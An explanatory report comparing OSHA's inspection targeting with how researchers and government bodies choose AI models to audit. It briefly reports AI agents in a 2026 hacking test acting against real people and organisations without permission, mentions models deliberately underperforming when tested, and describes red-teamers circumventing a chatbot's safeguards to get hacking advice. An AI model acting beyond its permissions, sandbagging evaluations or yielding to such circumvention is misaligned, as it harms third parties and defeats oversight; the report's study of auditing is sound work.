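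The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) says inspectors end up finding "sheep in wolves' clothing", firms with high reported injury rates that turn out to comply fully with the rules. Some dangerous firms report low rates because their records are inaccurate. Others have hazards that haven't seriously hurt anyone yet, so even accurate injury rates wouldn't reveal them. The article suggests looking for other warning signs, such as financial trouble or violations of unrelated regulations.

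It is unclear how much employers under-report injuries. Johnson and colleagues cite audits of OSHA's survey that found little misreporting, and a Minnesota study that compared the survey with workers' compensation claims and found no systematic under-reporting. Other research has found that official figures miss many injuries, especially at small firms. Employers report amputations accurately but often miss hearing loss, carpal tunnel syndrome and diseases caused by work. Targeting based on these figures therefore favours sudden, obvious injuries over those that develop slowly, even if every employer is honest.

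Under-reporting could also bias estimates of what inspections achieve. An employer that has just been inspected might report fewer injuries to avoid another inspection, which would make safety appear to improve when it hadn't. Inspections could also lead employers to keep better records, which would hide a real improvement. Johnson and colleagues focused on serious injuries partly because these are harder to leave out, and they checked their results by excluding employers that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping.

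The random samples in the 2025 programme partly address this problem. An employer that reports a low rate, or reports nothing, can now be inspected for that reason alone, but the chance is very small because there are only about 390 inspections a year across all four lists.

### Hard hazards and AI audits

Workplace violence is an example of a difficult hazard that gets little attention. Safety+Health's *DOL OIG to audit OSHA's workplace violence prevention efforts* reports that it caused 849 of the 5,486 deaths from injuries at work in the United States in 2022, or 15.5 per cent. In 2018 OSHA cited an employer for failing to protect workers from violence in five of its 32,023 inspections and sent a warning letter about it in 53. By contrast, a single programme on falls accounted for 5,490 inspections.

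These numbers overstate the neglect, because they count only inspections that led to a citation or letter about violence, and inspectors may have looked into violence during others. Employers may also have been unable to prevent many of the killings. Still, the difference is very large, and employer size doesn't explain it. OSHA has detailed rules on falls, and an inspector can photograph a missing guardrail. For violence, the inspector has to rely on the employer's general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards, and show that the employer could have done more.

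AI audits are likely to have the same bias, since some faults are much easier to find and prove than others. Thousands of users will notice if a chatbot insults people or invents legal cases, but they are unlikely to notice that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or that it deliberately performs worse when a task looks like a test. Auditors who rely on complaints or standard tests may examine a large company's chatbot many times and never look for its most dangerous faults. They may also overlook a small developer's specialised biology model, which would need little computing to run but an expert to judge its answers. In both cases, better tests and more specialists would help more than extra computing.

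Relying on what developers disclose can also punish honesty. A developer that tests its model thoroughly and publishes every fault will look worse than one that barely tests, so it will draw more audits if auditors concentrate on the developers with the most reported faults. OSHA's rankings can likewise punish employers who keep honest records. Auditors therefore also need to audit some developers that report few problems or publish nothing.

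For OSHA, expected harm was nearly as good a guide to choosing workplaces as preventable harm, which is hard to estimate. If that were also true of AI, auditors could choose systems by how much harm they seem likely to cause, without knowing exactly how much an audit would help. But Johnson and colleagues could predict injuries because they had years of injury records for thousands of similar workplaces. AI auditors have no such records for the newest models, and few of the harms they worry about most have happened yet.

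## Which AI models researchers test

Academic researchers mostly test closed models, but usually not the best ones available. They have small budgets and are free to choose which models they test, so if limited budgets steer auditors towards cheap models, the effect should be visible in their choices. Some of the evidence fits this explanation, but researchers also keep testing old models after better ones have become cheaper, which doesn't save money.

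### How far researchers are behind the best model

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, for work on language models dated January 2022 to April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates and kept the 18,574 that tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. About a third of these were in medicine, and the rest included law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

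To compare models, Gringras and Salahshoor used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the strongest model the researchers had tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. They could do this for 12,668 papers.

The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median paper was about ten months behind. The gap widened by about 4 points a year. In 17 per cent of papers, the researchers had tested the best model on the market, so there was no gap.

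The size of the gap is uncertain because most researchers don't report when they ran their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor could read the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and only 18 per cent of those gave a date. For the others, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. If they had assumed no delay, the median gap would have been 14.84 points, and with a delay of a year it would have been 3.83.

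In the 746 papers that gave a test date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or a little over three months of progress. Researchers who record their test dates may take more care to use a recent model, so the gap for all papers could well be larger. We can be fairly confident that researchers lag behind the best models, but not that they lag by ten months. We can be more confident that the gap is widening, because it grew by at least 1.8 points a year under every assumed delay.

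Gringras and Salahshoor classified about 8 per cent of the papers from 2025 and early 2026 as testing nothing newer than GPT-3.5. But most of those papers named the model only as "ChatGPT", which they counted as a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. ChatGPT ran on newer models by 2025, so many of these researchers had probably tested something better. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead interpreted "ChatGPT" according to the date of the test, the median gap for all papers fell only slightly, to 9.01 points.

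A lag matters more if readers take the results as current. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general, not about the model the researchers tested. A doctor who reads that "AI" fails at a diagnosis may not realise that the finding concerns a model two generations old. Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear difference in strength between the models tested in papers with negative conclusions and those tested in papers with positive ones.

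### Testing the weaker model in a family

Companies often sell a strong, expensive model alongside a weaker, cheaper one. If price influences researchers, we would expect them to often test only the cheaper model. Gringras and Salahshoor looked for papers that tested a model when its developer already offered a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of the tested model. They found 4,014, equal to about a third of the papers in the main analysis. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points.

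This difference is positive by construction, because the comparison includes only papers for which a stronger model existed. It also depends heavily on the 2,588 of the 4,014 papers whose researchers had tested GPT-3.5 Turbo but not GPT-4. Those two models only just met the 90-day rule. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 puts them 91 days apart, and using that date reduces the median difference to 8.54 points. On Artificial Analysis' index, the median difference is zero, and Gringras and Salahshoor could not identify why.

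The choice of GPT-3.5 over GPT-4 is what we would expect if money mattered. In 2023 anyone could use GPT-3.5 for free in ChatGPT, while using GPT-4 meant subscribing for $20 a month or paying much more per query. Although $20 is less than an hour of a researcher's time costs, some researchers may still have had no budget for software, and others may not have wanted to claim the money back. OpenAI also had a waiting list at first for programmers who wanted to use GPT-4, so limited access could also have led researchers to choose GPT-3.5.

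### Closed and popular models get the most attention

Researchers do not neglect closed models as a group. Gringras and Salahshoor identified the strongest model tested in each paper where they could, and 87 per cent of these models came from four families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. Only Llama consists mainly of open-weight models. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a review of 187 studies, found that 91 per cent had tested ChatGPT and only 13 per cent had tested any open-source model. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* reviewed 137 studies, and almost all the models they tested were closed. This is unsurprising, since a doctor can test ChatGPT in a web browser.

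Some researchers test open models in bulk. *OpenMedEval* tested 172 open-source models on 326,100 medical questions. It selected models for being open rather than small, and they ranged from half a billion to 671 billion parameters. The largest need expensive hardware, so the study did not avoid systems that are costly to evaluate.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied evaluations of seven social issues, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. They examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each report's detail on each issue from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a well-explained one.

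Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and outsiders' evaluations scored 2.64. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a developer got a zero for any issue it ignored, while the outside evaluations were found by searching for studies of each issue. The scores also measure how fully an evaluation is described, not whether it was sound.

Outsiders evaluated American models most often, followed by Chinese ones. Reuel and colleagues attribute this mainly to popularity, though they had no reliable data on how many people use each closed model. Their search started partly from well-known models, which would also make obscure ones look less studied than they are. They think this bias is too small to explain the pattern.

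Reuel and colleagues recorded whether each model was open or closed, but they used this to explain how detailed the evaluations were, not how many each model received. The study therefore can't show whether outsiders neglect closed models. They also left out developers' joint work with METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which mostly concerns other risks.

Concentrating on popular models can be reasonable, since their faults affect more people. But obscure models may serve people whose languages or circumstances popular models handle poorly, and a dangerous model can do serious damage even with few users.

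### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Closed models got most of the exposure on the best-known public leaderboard, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), even though anyone can download open models. Arena shows users two anonymous answers to their question and asks them to choose the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on about 2 million of these contests, or "battles", and 243 models.

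An estimated 61.4 per cent of the data from battles went to closed models, 29.7 per cent to 83 open-weight models, and 8.9 per cent to 41 fully open-source models. If the remaining 119 models were all closed, the average closed model received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as the average fully open-source one.

Singh and colleagues gave two reasons for the difference. The site showed some companies' models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 per cent of a day's battles, while no model from the small company Reka exceeded 3.3 per cent. The site had also retired a larger share of open-weight models (88 per cent) than of closed ones (80 per cent).

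LMArena, which ran the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, putting the share of open models at 40.9 per cent and criticising a figure of 8.8 per cent for leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. But the two open groups in Singh and colleagues' estimates add up to 38.6 per cent, so by both sides' figures closed models received roughly 60 per cent.

LMArena and its critics disagree about why closed models appeared more often. LMArena replied that it showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, because users preferred this. Singh and colleagues argued that the site should show a model more often when its score was still uncertain, as the site's organisers had once proposed. The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* accepted by the NeurIPS conference kept the claim that closed models appeared more often. Both sides had an interest in the outcome.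 LMArena was defending its site, and several of the critics worked for Cohere, which had submitted open-weight models and thought the site showed them too rarely.

Singh and colleagues also found that large companies tested many unreleased versions on the site and could withhold all but the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, an open-weight family, so this practice favoured large companies more than closed models. LMArena said any developer could do the same, and that the advantage disappeared as new votes came in.

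The site's rules have since changed. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that public models normally have an equal chance of appearing, but that new or leading ones may appear more often. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer mentions new or leading models but still allows adjustments for users' benefit. Both versions let the site retire a model if several developers offer cheaper models that score higher, so a high price can count against a model only if it also scores lower than its rivals.

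Arena's scarcest resource is its users' attention, and it has directed more of that attention to strong, popular models than to weak ones. A site that has to attract users has the opposite incentives from an auditor who wants to complete as many audits as possible.

### Why researchers might choose older models

Gringras and Salahshoor do not know why researchers chose the models they tested, because only 16 of the 137 studies of health advice explained the choice.

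Price could explain why researchers test a weaker model from the same family, but it doesn't explain well why they test an old one. The price of a given level of ability falls so fast that a new model is often both better and cheaper than an old one. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 at a lower price than GPT-4 and let free users of ChatGPT try it, so researchers who wanted to save money had little reason to stay with GPT-4. Yet until the third quarter of 2025, GPT-4 was the model that was most often the strongest one tested in a published paper. Some researchers may have used a later version, because Gringras and Salahshoor counted any unspecified "GPT-4" as the original.

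Publication delay explains some of this, since a paper that appears in 2025 may report tests from 2024. Gringras and Salahshoor tried to account for the delay by comparing each model with the best one available when the tests took place, but for most papers they had to guess the test date. If the real delay was often longer than the 180 days they assumed, the models were less out of date when tested than they seem. Delay doesn't explain everything, though, because a gap remains in the papers that give a test date.

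Gaps also differ between fields, with a median of 3.09 points in scientific reasoning and 12.63 in education. Researchers in both fields pay the same price for the same model, so the difference must come from something else, such as their budgets, how long their studies take or how closely they follow new releases.

Researchers can also choose a cheap model because it is popular, rather than to save money. In *Battle of the Bots*, a study of chatbots' advice on bone and joint infections, the researchers bought subscriptions but tested free versions first, because most people use those. Someone who saw only the list of models might conclude that the team couldn't afford better ones. The free version may well be the right one to test if most patients use it, even though it is less capable than the best model.

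Some researchers may choose a model so that others can repeat their work. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* argues that closed models are suitable for showing that some language model can do a task, but that reliable evaluation requires a fixed version. One review system for language research tells reviewers not to demand comparisons with closed models. Open-weight models are rare in the medical studies, though, and they would dominate if reproducibility were the main concern. Researchers who care about reproducibility might still keep testing an old model to compare their results with earlier ones.

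Access better explains why studies mostly test closed models than why they lag behind the latest releases. Researchers can use the most popular closed models in a web browser, but they can often use the latest free version as easily as an older one. Where the best model is available only to paying customers or in certain countries, the effects of access and price are hard to separate.

### How to separate the explanations

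The most direct way to learn why researchers chose a model is to ask them. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist on which authors would give their reason for testing a particular model when its developer offers stronger or weaker ones. The answers would be imperfect, since few researchers like to admit choosing a model because it was free, but they would be better than the current lack of explanation.

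Another method is to compare each tested model with the best one available at a similar price. Suppose the best model scores 150, the best affordable one scores 144 and the researchers tested one that scores 138. Price could explain at most 6 points of the 12-point gap, because the researchers could have afforded the model that scores 144. Gringras and Salahshoor planned such a comparison, with a limit of ten times the price of the cheapest lower-tier model, but they didn't have the past prices they needed.

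Price cuts could provide stronger evidence. If price matters, researchers should test a model more often soon after its price falls, compared with similar models whose prices stay the same. But companies often cut a model's price when they release its successor, and researchers may switch to the successor then. The comparison also requires the date of each test, which most papers don't report.

Gringras and Salahshoor didn't collect information on funding, and they dropped a planned measure of the type of institution researchers worked for. Comparing groups with and without funding would show whether funded groups test newer models. But even a large difference might not be due to funding, because well-funded groups may also have more contacts in AI companies and more staff who follow new releases.

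A lottery for funding would avoid that problem. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that funders pay for access to models. A funder with more applicants than money could choose among them at random, much as OSHA's software chose workplaces for inspection, and later compare the models that the winners and the other applicants tested. Lack of money was holding the other applicants back if the winners used stronger models, but not if the winners only asked more questions of the same old model.

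### Neglect of a model and neglect of a question

Researchers may study a popular model hundreds of times without answering the most important questions, such as how it affects patients. Of the 187 ophthalmology studies, 168 used only text, though eye doctors rely heavily on images. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a review by Chen and colleagues (2026) that found 4,609 studies of language models in medicine but only 19 prospective randomised trials. Asking ChatGPT a set of exam questions takes an afternoon, while a trial with doctors and patients can take years.

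Researchers may also test a strong model in a way that hides what it can do. Among papers with readable full text that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, only 21 per cent reported whether researchers had turned it on. Among papers that tested a model capable of using tools, only 5.6 per cent reported whether researchers had let it use them. Researchers may have used these features without reporting it, but without that information, readers can't tell whether a poor result reflects the model or its settings.

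Repeating one kind of test also lets developers prepare for it. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. On 500 questions from the site, the version trained without this data won 23.5 per cent of comparisons against a rival model, while the version trained with the most won 49.9 per cent. The added data did not improve the model's score on a general knowledge exam. LMArena objected that another AI model had judged the answers, so the result might not hold for real users. Still, a model that does well on a test its developer has seen many times may not do as well on other tests.

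What outsiders can learn depends on both the question and the type of access:

| Question | Through an interface | With downloaded parameters |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the model answer exam questions? | Yes, for the version available that day | Yes |
| Will another team get the same result next year? | Only if the developer keeps the version available | Usually |
| Which internal processes produce an answer? | No | Sometimes |
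| How much energy did training use? | Only from the developer | Only from the developer |
| Who labelled the training data, and on what terms? | Only from the developer | Only from the developer |

Researchers who study a model's internal workings have to use open-weight models. Paying for more queries to a closed model would not give them access to its internals. They may therefore examine a less capable open-weight model more thoroughly than a leading closed one, even if far fewer people test the open-weight model.

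Openness doesn't help with the last two questions either. Only 8 per cent of the developers' reports that Reuel and colleagues examined mentioned the people who label data or moderate content, and outsiders published almost nothing on the subject. Outsiders can measure the electricity a downloaded model uses when it runs, but to estimate the energy use and emissions from training it, they need to know how much computing the developer used and where. One person Reuel and colleagues interviewed said some computing companies won't reveal even a data centre's postcode.

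Developers have shown that they can report more than they do now. Their reporting on environmental impact declined sharply after the third quarter of 2023, and Meta's reports on bias became less detailed between its early models and its latest. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, from a for-profit company, said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect the company's business figures or are required by regulation.

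## Which AI systems government bodies examine

Government auditors don't generally avoid costly AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute concentrates on the newest closed models, which are among the most expensive to test. In the autumn of 2026, it lost early access to new models for 17 days, for reasons unrelated to its budget. New York City's consumer agency missed most of the apparent violations of a law on hiring software, even though much of the checking consists of reading what employers have published.

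### How the UK institute chooses models

The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed, had about two dozen researchers when it explained its method. It couldn't evaluate every released model, so it chose those most likely to have harmful capabilities. It estimated this risk partly from how much computing power the developer had used for training and how easily people would be able to get the model. It considered both openly released models and those whose developers controlled access.

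This rule makes the institute more likely to test models that took more computing to train, which are usually larger and so cost more to run. Unlike a ranking by yield per dollar, the published rule doesn't mention cost, though staff may still consider it in practice.

The AI Security Institute now has priority access to publicly funded computers worth more than £1.5 billion, in addition to its funding of £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million but did not say over how many years (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)).

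By late 2025, the AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 leading systems in two years. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* focuses on the most capable models and adds open-source ones "where relevant", but doesn't give the number of each. The institute's blog gives a rough idea of the split between closed and open models. Up to November 2026, the blog's titles and summaries named twelve models that the institute had evaluated. Nine were closed, six of them from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. The other three were the Chinese models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3, which their developers had released, or were about to release, as open-weight models.

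The blog leaves out some of the institute's work. It doesn't name any Google models, for example, although The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute found major safety gaps in Google's Gemini. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government doesn't give "a running commentary" on the models being tested (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

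The British institute examines closed models by agreement with their developers, often before release. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

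These tests go further than standard question sets. The Star describes a team that spent about six hours getting OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking advice despite its safeguards. It also reports that the institute's researchers don't learn how the leading models are trained, but the institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both statements could be true if companies explain their methods in general terms but withhold the details.

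The AI Security Institute also examines some specialised systems. In October 2026 it published work on open-weight models of proteins and on whether AI agents could rebuild biological tools from a published description. A rule that selected systems only by the computing power used to train them might have missed these.

The institute is therefore a clear counterexample to the claim that large or closed systems go unaudited. It's a weaker counterexample to the claim that their developers go undeterred, because it has no regulatory power and can't penalise anyone. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 even though the institute had found ways round the model's safeguards. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested the model before launch (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). The head of the institute's team that attacks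 safeguards says developers do try to fix what the institute finds.

### What the UK tests cost

The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives prices for testing closed and open-weight models. One test simulates an attack on a company's network and allows up to 100 million tokens per run. At list prices, a run cost about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute used other providers for the open-weight models, so its actual costs may have differed.

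Based on these figures, a full set of hacking tests would cost roughly $1,600 on Opus 4.6 and $22 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. For Opus 4.6, ten runs of the network attack cost about $850. The institute also gave each model 70 shorter tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, or 875 million tokens at most. At the same average price per token, those tasks add about $740.

An auditor with a budget only for computing could therefore test about 70 models like DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of testing one Opus 4.6. But $1,600 is less than half a week's pay for a researcher at the top of the institute's scale, who earns £145,000 a year (about $3,700 a week). Staff time is scarcer than money for computing, and the institute has no reason to avoid a model because it costs $1,600 to run instead of $22.

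It chose the two open-weight models because they seemed likely to lead their class in hacking ability. They performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, so defenders have roughly that long to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. Open-weight models also add to the risk because users can remove their safeguards and developers can never withdraw them once downloaded. There are therefore reasons to examine such models besides ease of access.

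Testing capable models safely adds to the cost. During a routine hacking test in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without the institute's permission. The institute has since tightened the security of its tests and says more work remains. Any auditor of such models, open or closed, has to pay for similar precautions.

### Why the US center publishes on Chinese models

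The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star. At the exchange rate in that article, the UK institute's £66 million is almost nine times as much. The American center and its predecessor have published evaluations of:

- the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both closed, before their release in 2024 and jointly with the UK
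- three DeepSeek models in 2025, compared with four American models
- DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026
- GLM-5.2, which its Chinese developer released in June 2026
- Kimi K3, jointly with the UK, in July 2026.

The center's move from closed American models to Chinese open-weight ones fits the argument that small budgets steer audits. But a $1,600 set of hacking tests would use less than 0.02 per cent of the center's budget. The center also wasn't avoiding American models, since it had to run them to compare them with DeepSeek's.

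Openness doesn't explain the choice well either. American companies have released open-weight models too, but none is the main subject of an evaluation on this list. When the two institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3, its developer had not yet released the parameters for download (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

Politics explains the choice of systems better than budgets do. The Trump administration ordered the 2025 comparison of DeepSeek with American models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" (MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* warned that DeepSeek's security flaws and censorship might threaten national security, and that its products were helping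 Chinese models spread quickly around the world. In 2026 the center again judged a Chinese model mainly against American ones, and found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

Risk probably explains which Chinese models the center chose. The UK institute examined the same three models in 2026 and said it tested two of them because of their capabilities. The third, Kimi K3, outperformed GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks and helped develop attacks without refusing, although it was well behind the leading American models (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The overlap between the center's and the institute's choices is only weak evidence, because the two work together and tested Kimi K3 jointly.

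Published evaluations may also give a misleading picture of what American officials examine. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), citing Politico, reports that in September 2026 the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. US agencies were therefore reviewing unreleased models, most of which were presumably closed. A government may publicise weaknesses in a rival country's models but not in those of its own companies, especially if the companies granted access in confidence. The list therefore mostly shows what the center publicises, which is only part of what the government examines.

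The center has also agreed to support evaluations of AI that federal agencies plan to buy, according to NIST. The choice of models for that work will depend partly on what the government wants to use.

### How EU law chooses the models

EU legislators decided in advance which models deserve the most scrutiny. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model could pose a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ basic calculations to train it. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, for example because it has many users, and a developer can argue that a model above it doesn't pose such a risk.

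A common rule of thumb for language models puts the number of training calculations at

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training text.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, well above the threshold. BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022, has 176 billion parameters but trained on only about 366 billion tokens. Its training used about 4 × 10²³ calculations, or one twenty-fifth of the threshold. Whether the law covers a model therefore depends on its size and number of training tokens together, whether the model is open or closed.

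The threshold for training computing tends to select the models that are most expensive to run. But training computing is only a rough guide to danger. It doesn't count the computing a model uses while it works, which the UK institute found could greatly increase the model's ability to hack. A small model that specialises in biology could also be dangerous while falling far below the threshold.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, request access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer that refuses the Office access therefore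 risks a penalty, which it would not risk by refusing the UK institute.

The European Commission's AI Office intends to begin with private discussions with developers rather than tests or fines. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls these discussions a "first tool of choice" and reserves the new powers for cases where they aren't sufficient. Developers already had to tell the Commission when they were building one of the most advanced models and to assess its risks. The Commission describes receiving this information and discussing it with them, but mentions no model that the office had tested itself.

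Forkast, a news site, reports that on 29 August the office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and issued no fines in the first month. If that is accurate, the office began with the power that takes the fewest resources and used it widely. That would be a sensible way to decide which models to examine closely, but the office would also do this if it lacked the staff for anything more.

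Staffing may well be a problem. In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain considered the EU AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. That would be about five people for each of 30 developers. The Commission was expanding its staff when enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

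A legal threshold ensures that oversight covers models that are costly to evaluate, but not that anyone examines them thoroughly. An office short of specialists could still neglect these models by reviewing every developer's paperwork but running no long tests.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law by checking whether employers have met these duties, but it doesn't test the software itself.

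In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance and problems in how the department handled complaints (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found only one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

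These figures cover the same companies, so they measure how well the department checked those companies, not how well complaints directed it to the right ones. If all 17 instances were violations and the Comptroller's team missed none, the department caught about one violation in 17. At that rate, under the formula for imperfect audits, even checking every employer would deter only those that stood to lose at least 16 times what they gained from a violation. The true detection rate is uncertain because these were only potential violations and some companies may have had more than one.

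Other findings suggest that relying on complaints made matters worse. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department handled complaints inconsistently and rarely began checks on its own initiative. It had particular trouble spotting violations when employers hadn't disclosed that they used AI, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reprinted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants often didn't know that software had screened them, so an employer that broke the law by not telling them also prevented the complaints that might have exposed it. OSHA has a similar problem with hazards that workers don't notice.

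Cost doesn't explain this neglect well. Checking an employer's website for a published bias audit takes far less time than testing a leading language model. Finding employers that use the software secretly is harder, but a large employer isn't necessarily harder to investigate than a small one. The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, so its enforcement may improve.

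### The four bodies compared

| Body | Budget and staff | How it gets access | How it chooses | What it is known to have examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff | By agreement for unreleased models; freely for open-weight ones | Estimated risk, partly from training computing and accessibility | More than 30 leading systems by late 2025, both closed and open |
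| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About $10 million in 2026 | By agreement, or through public release | At least partly by order of the administration | Two closed American models in 2024; mainly Chinese open-weight models since |
| EU AI Office | Still hiring; a think tank recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 | Legal power to request it, backed by fines | Mainly a legal threshold of training computing | Information and risk assessments from developers |
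| New York City's consumer agency | Shares its staff with other consumer and labour laws | Published audits and notices, complaints | Mostly complaints, with few checks of its own | Employers' compliance, but not the software |

Four cases are too few to establish a general pattern, especially since only two of these bodies publish tests of models, and those two have worked together on at least three models. The better-funded institute has published more on closed models, as we would expect if budgets determined which systems they test. But the two institutes also differ in their governments' politics and in what they make public, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of budget.

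The cases are more useful as counterexamples to the idea that limited budgets steer audits away from costly systems. The UK institute shows that a public auditor with a limited budget can concentrate on costly systems, and the EU shows that a law can require this focus. New York shows that an agency can neglect targets that are cheap to check. None of them shows how an institute would respond to a sharp budget cut, because the UK institute has been growing.

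### Money without permission

The UK institute has no legal power to see unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that companies restored its early access 17 days after the White House asked them to withhold new models. Its staff and funding didn't change during that time, so more money wouldn't have solved the problem. It could still examine models it already had and publicly available ones. On 28 September, for example, it published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, though it may have done the testing earlier.

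The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of British MPs, similarly warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents or any action when the government and a company disagree about safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, had also criticised this dependence on voluntary cooperation (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026).

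In the inspection game, the auditor's budget and the developer's permission each limit the share of releases that can be audited. If the auditor can afford to audit half of a developer's releases but the developer allows it to audit only one in ten, the audit rate is at most 0.1. Doubling the budget or making audits cheaper wouldn't raise that maximum, although either would help if money were the limit.

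Requiring the developer's consent to an audit can undermine deterrence even when the developer usually agrees. Suppose the developer decides separately for each release and refuses whenever it has skipped its safety tests. The auditor then examines only properly tested releases and finds no violations. Even if it audits nine releases in ten, the developer can skip tests on the tenth without any risk of being caught.

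Developers would be less likely to refuse early access if their refusals were public, because customers and officials might suspect them of hiding something. Ministers reduce this pressure by refusing to say which companies have given early access. But secrecy may be a condition of access, in which case publishing the names could lead some companies to cooperate less with the institute.

### Systems used only inside a company

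Permission matters most for models that a company uses only internally. Outsiders may not know about these models but may still be affected by them. On 29 November 2026 the UK institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. It thought, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. In an exchange with MPs about the letter, published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies.

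An auditor with inside access may still be unable to tell the public everything it finds. Liam Byrne, who chairs the MPs' committee on business and technology, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company might have good security reasons for such redactions, but readers of the published version can't judge whether it does.

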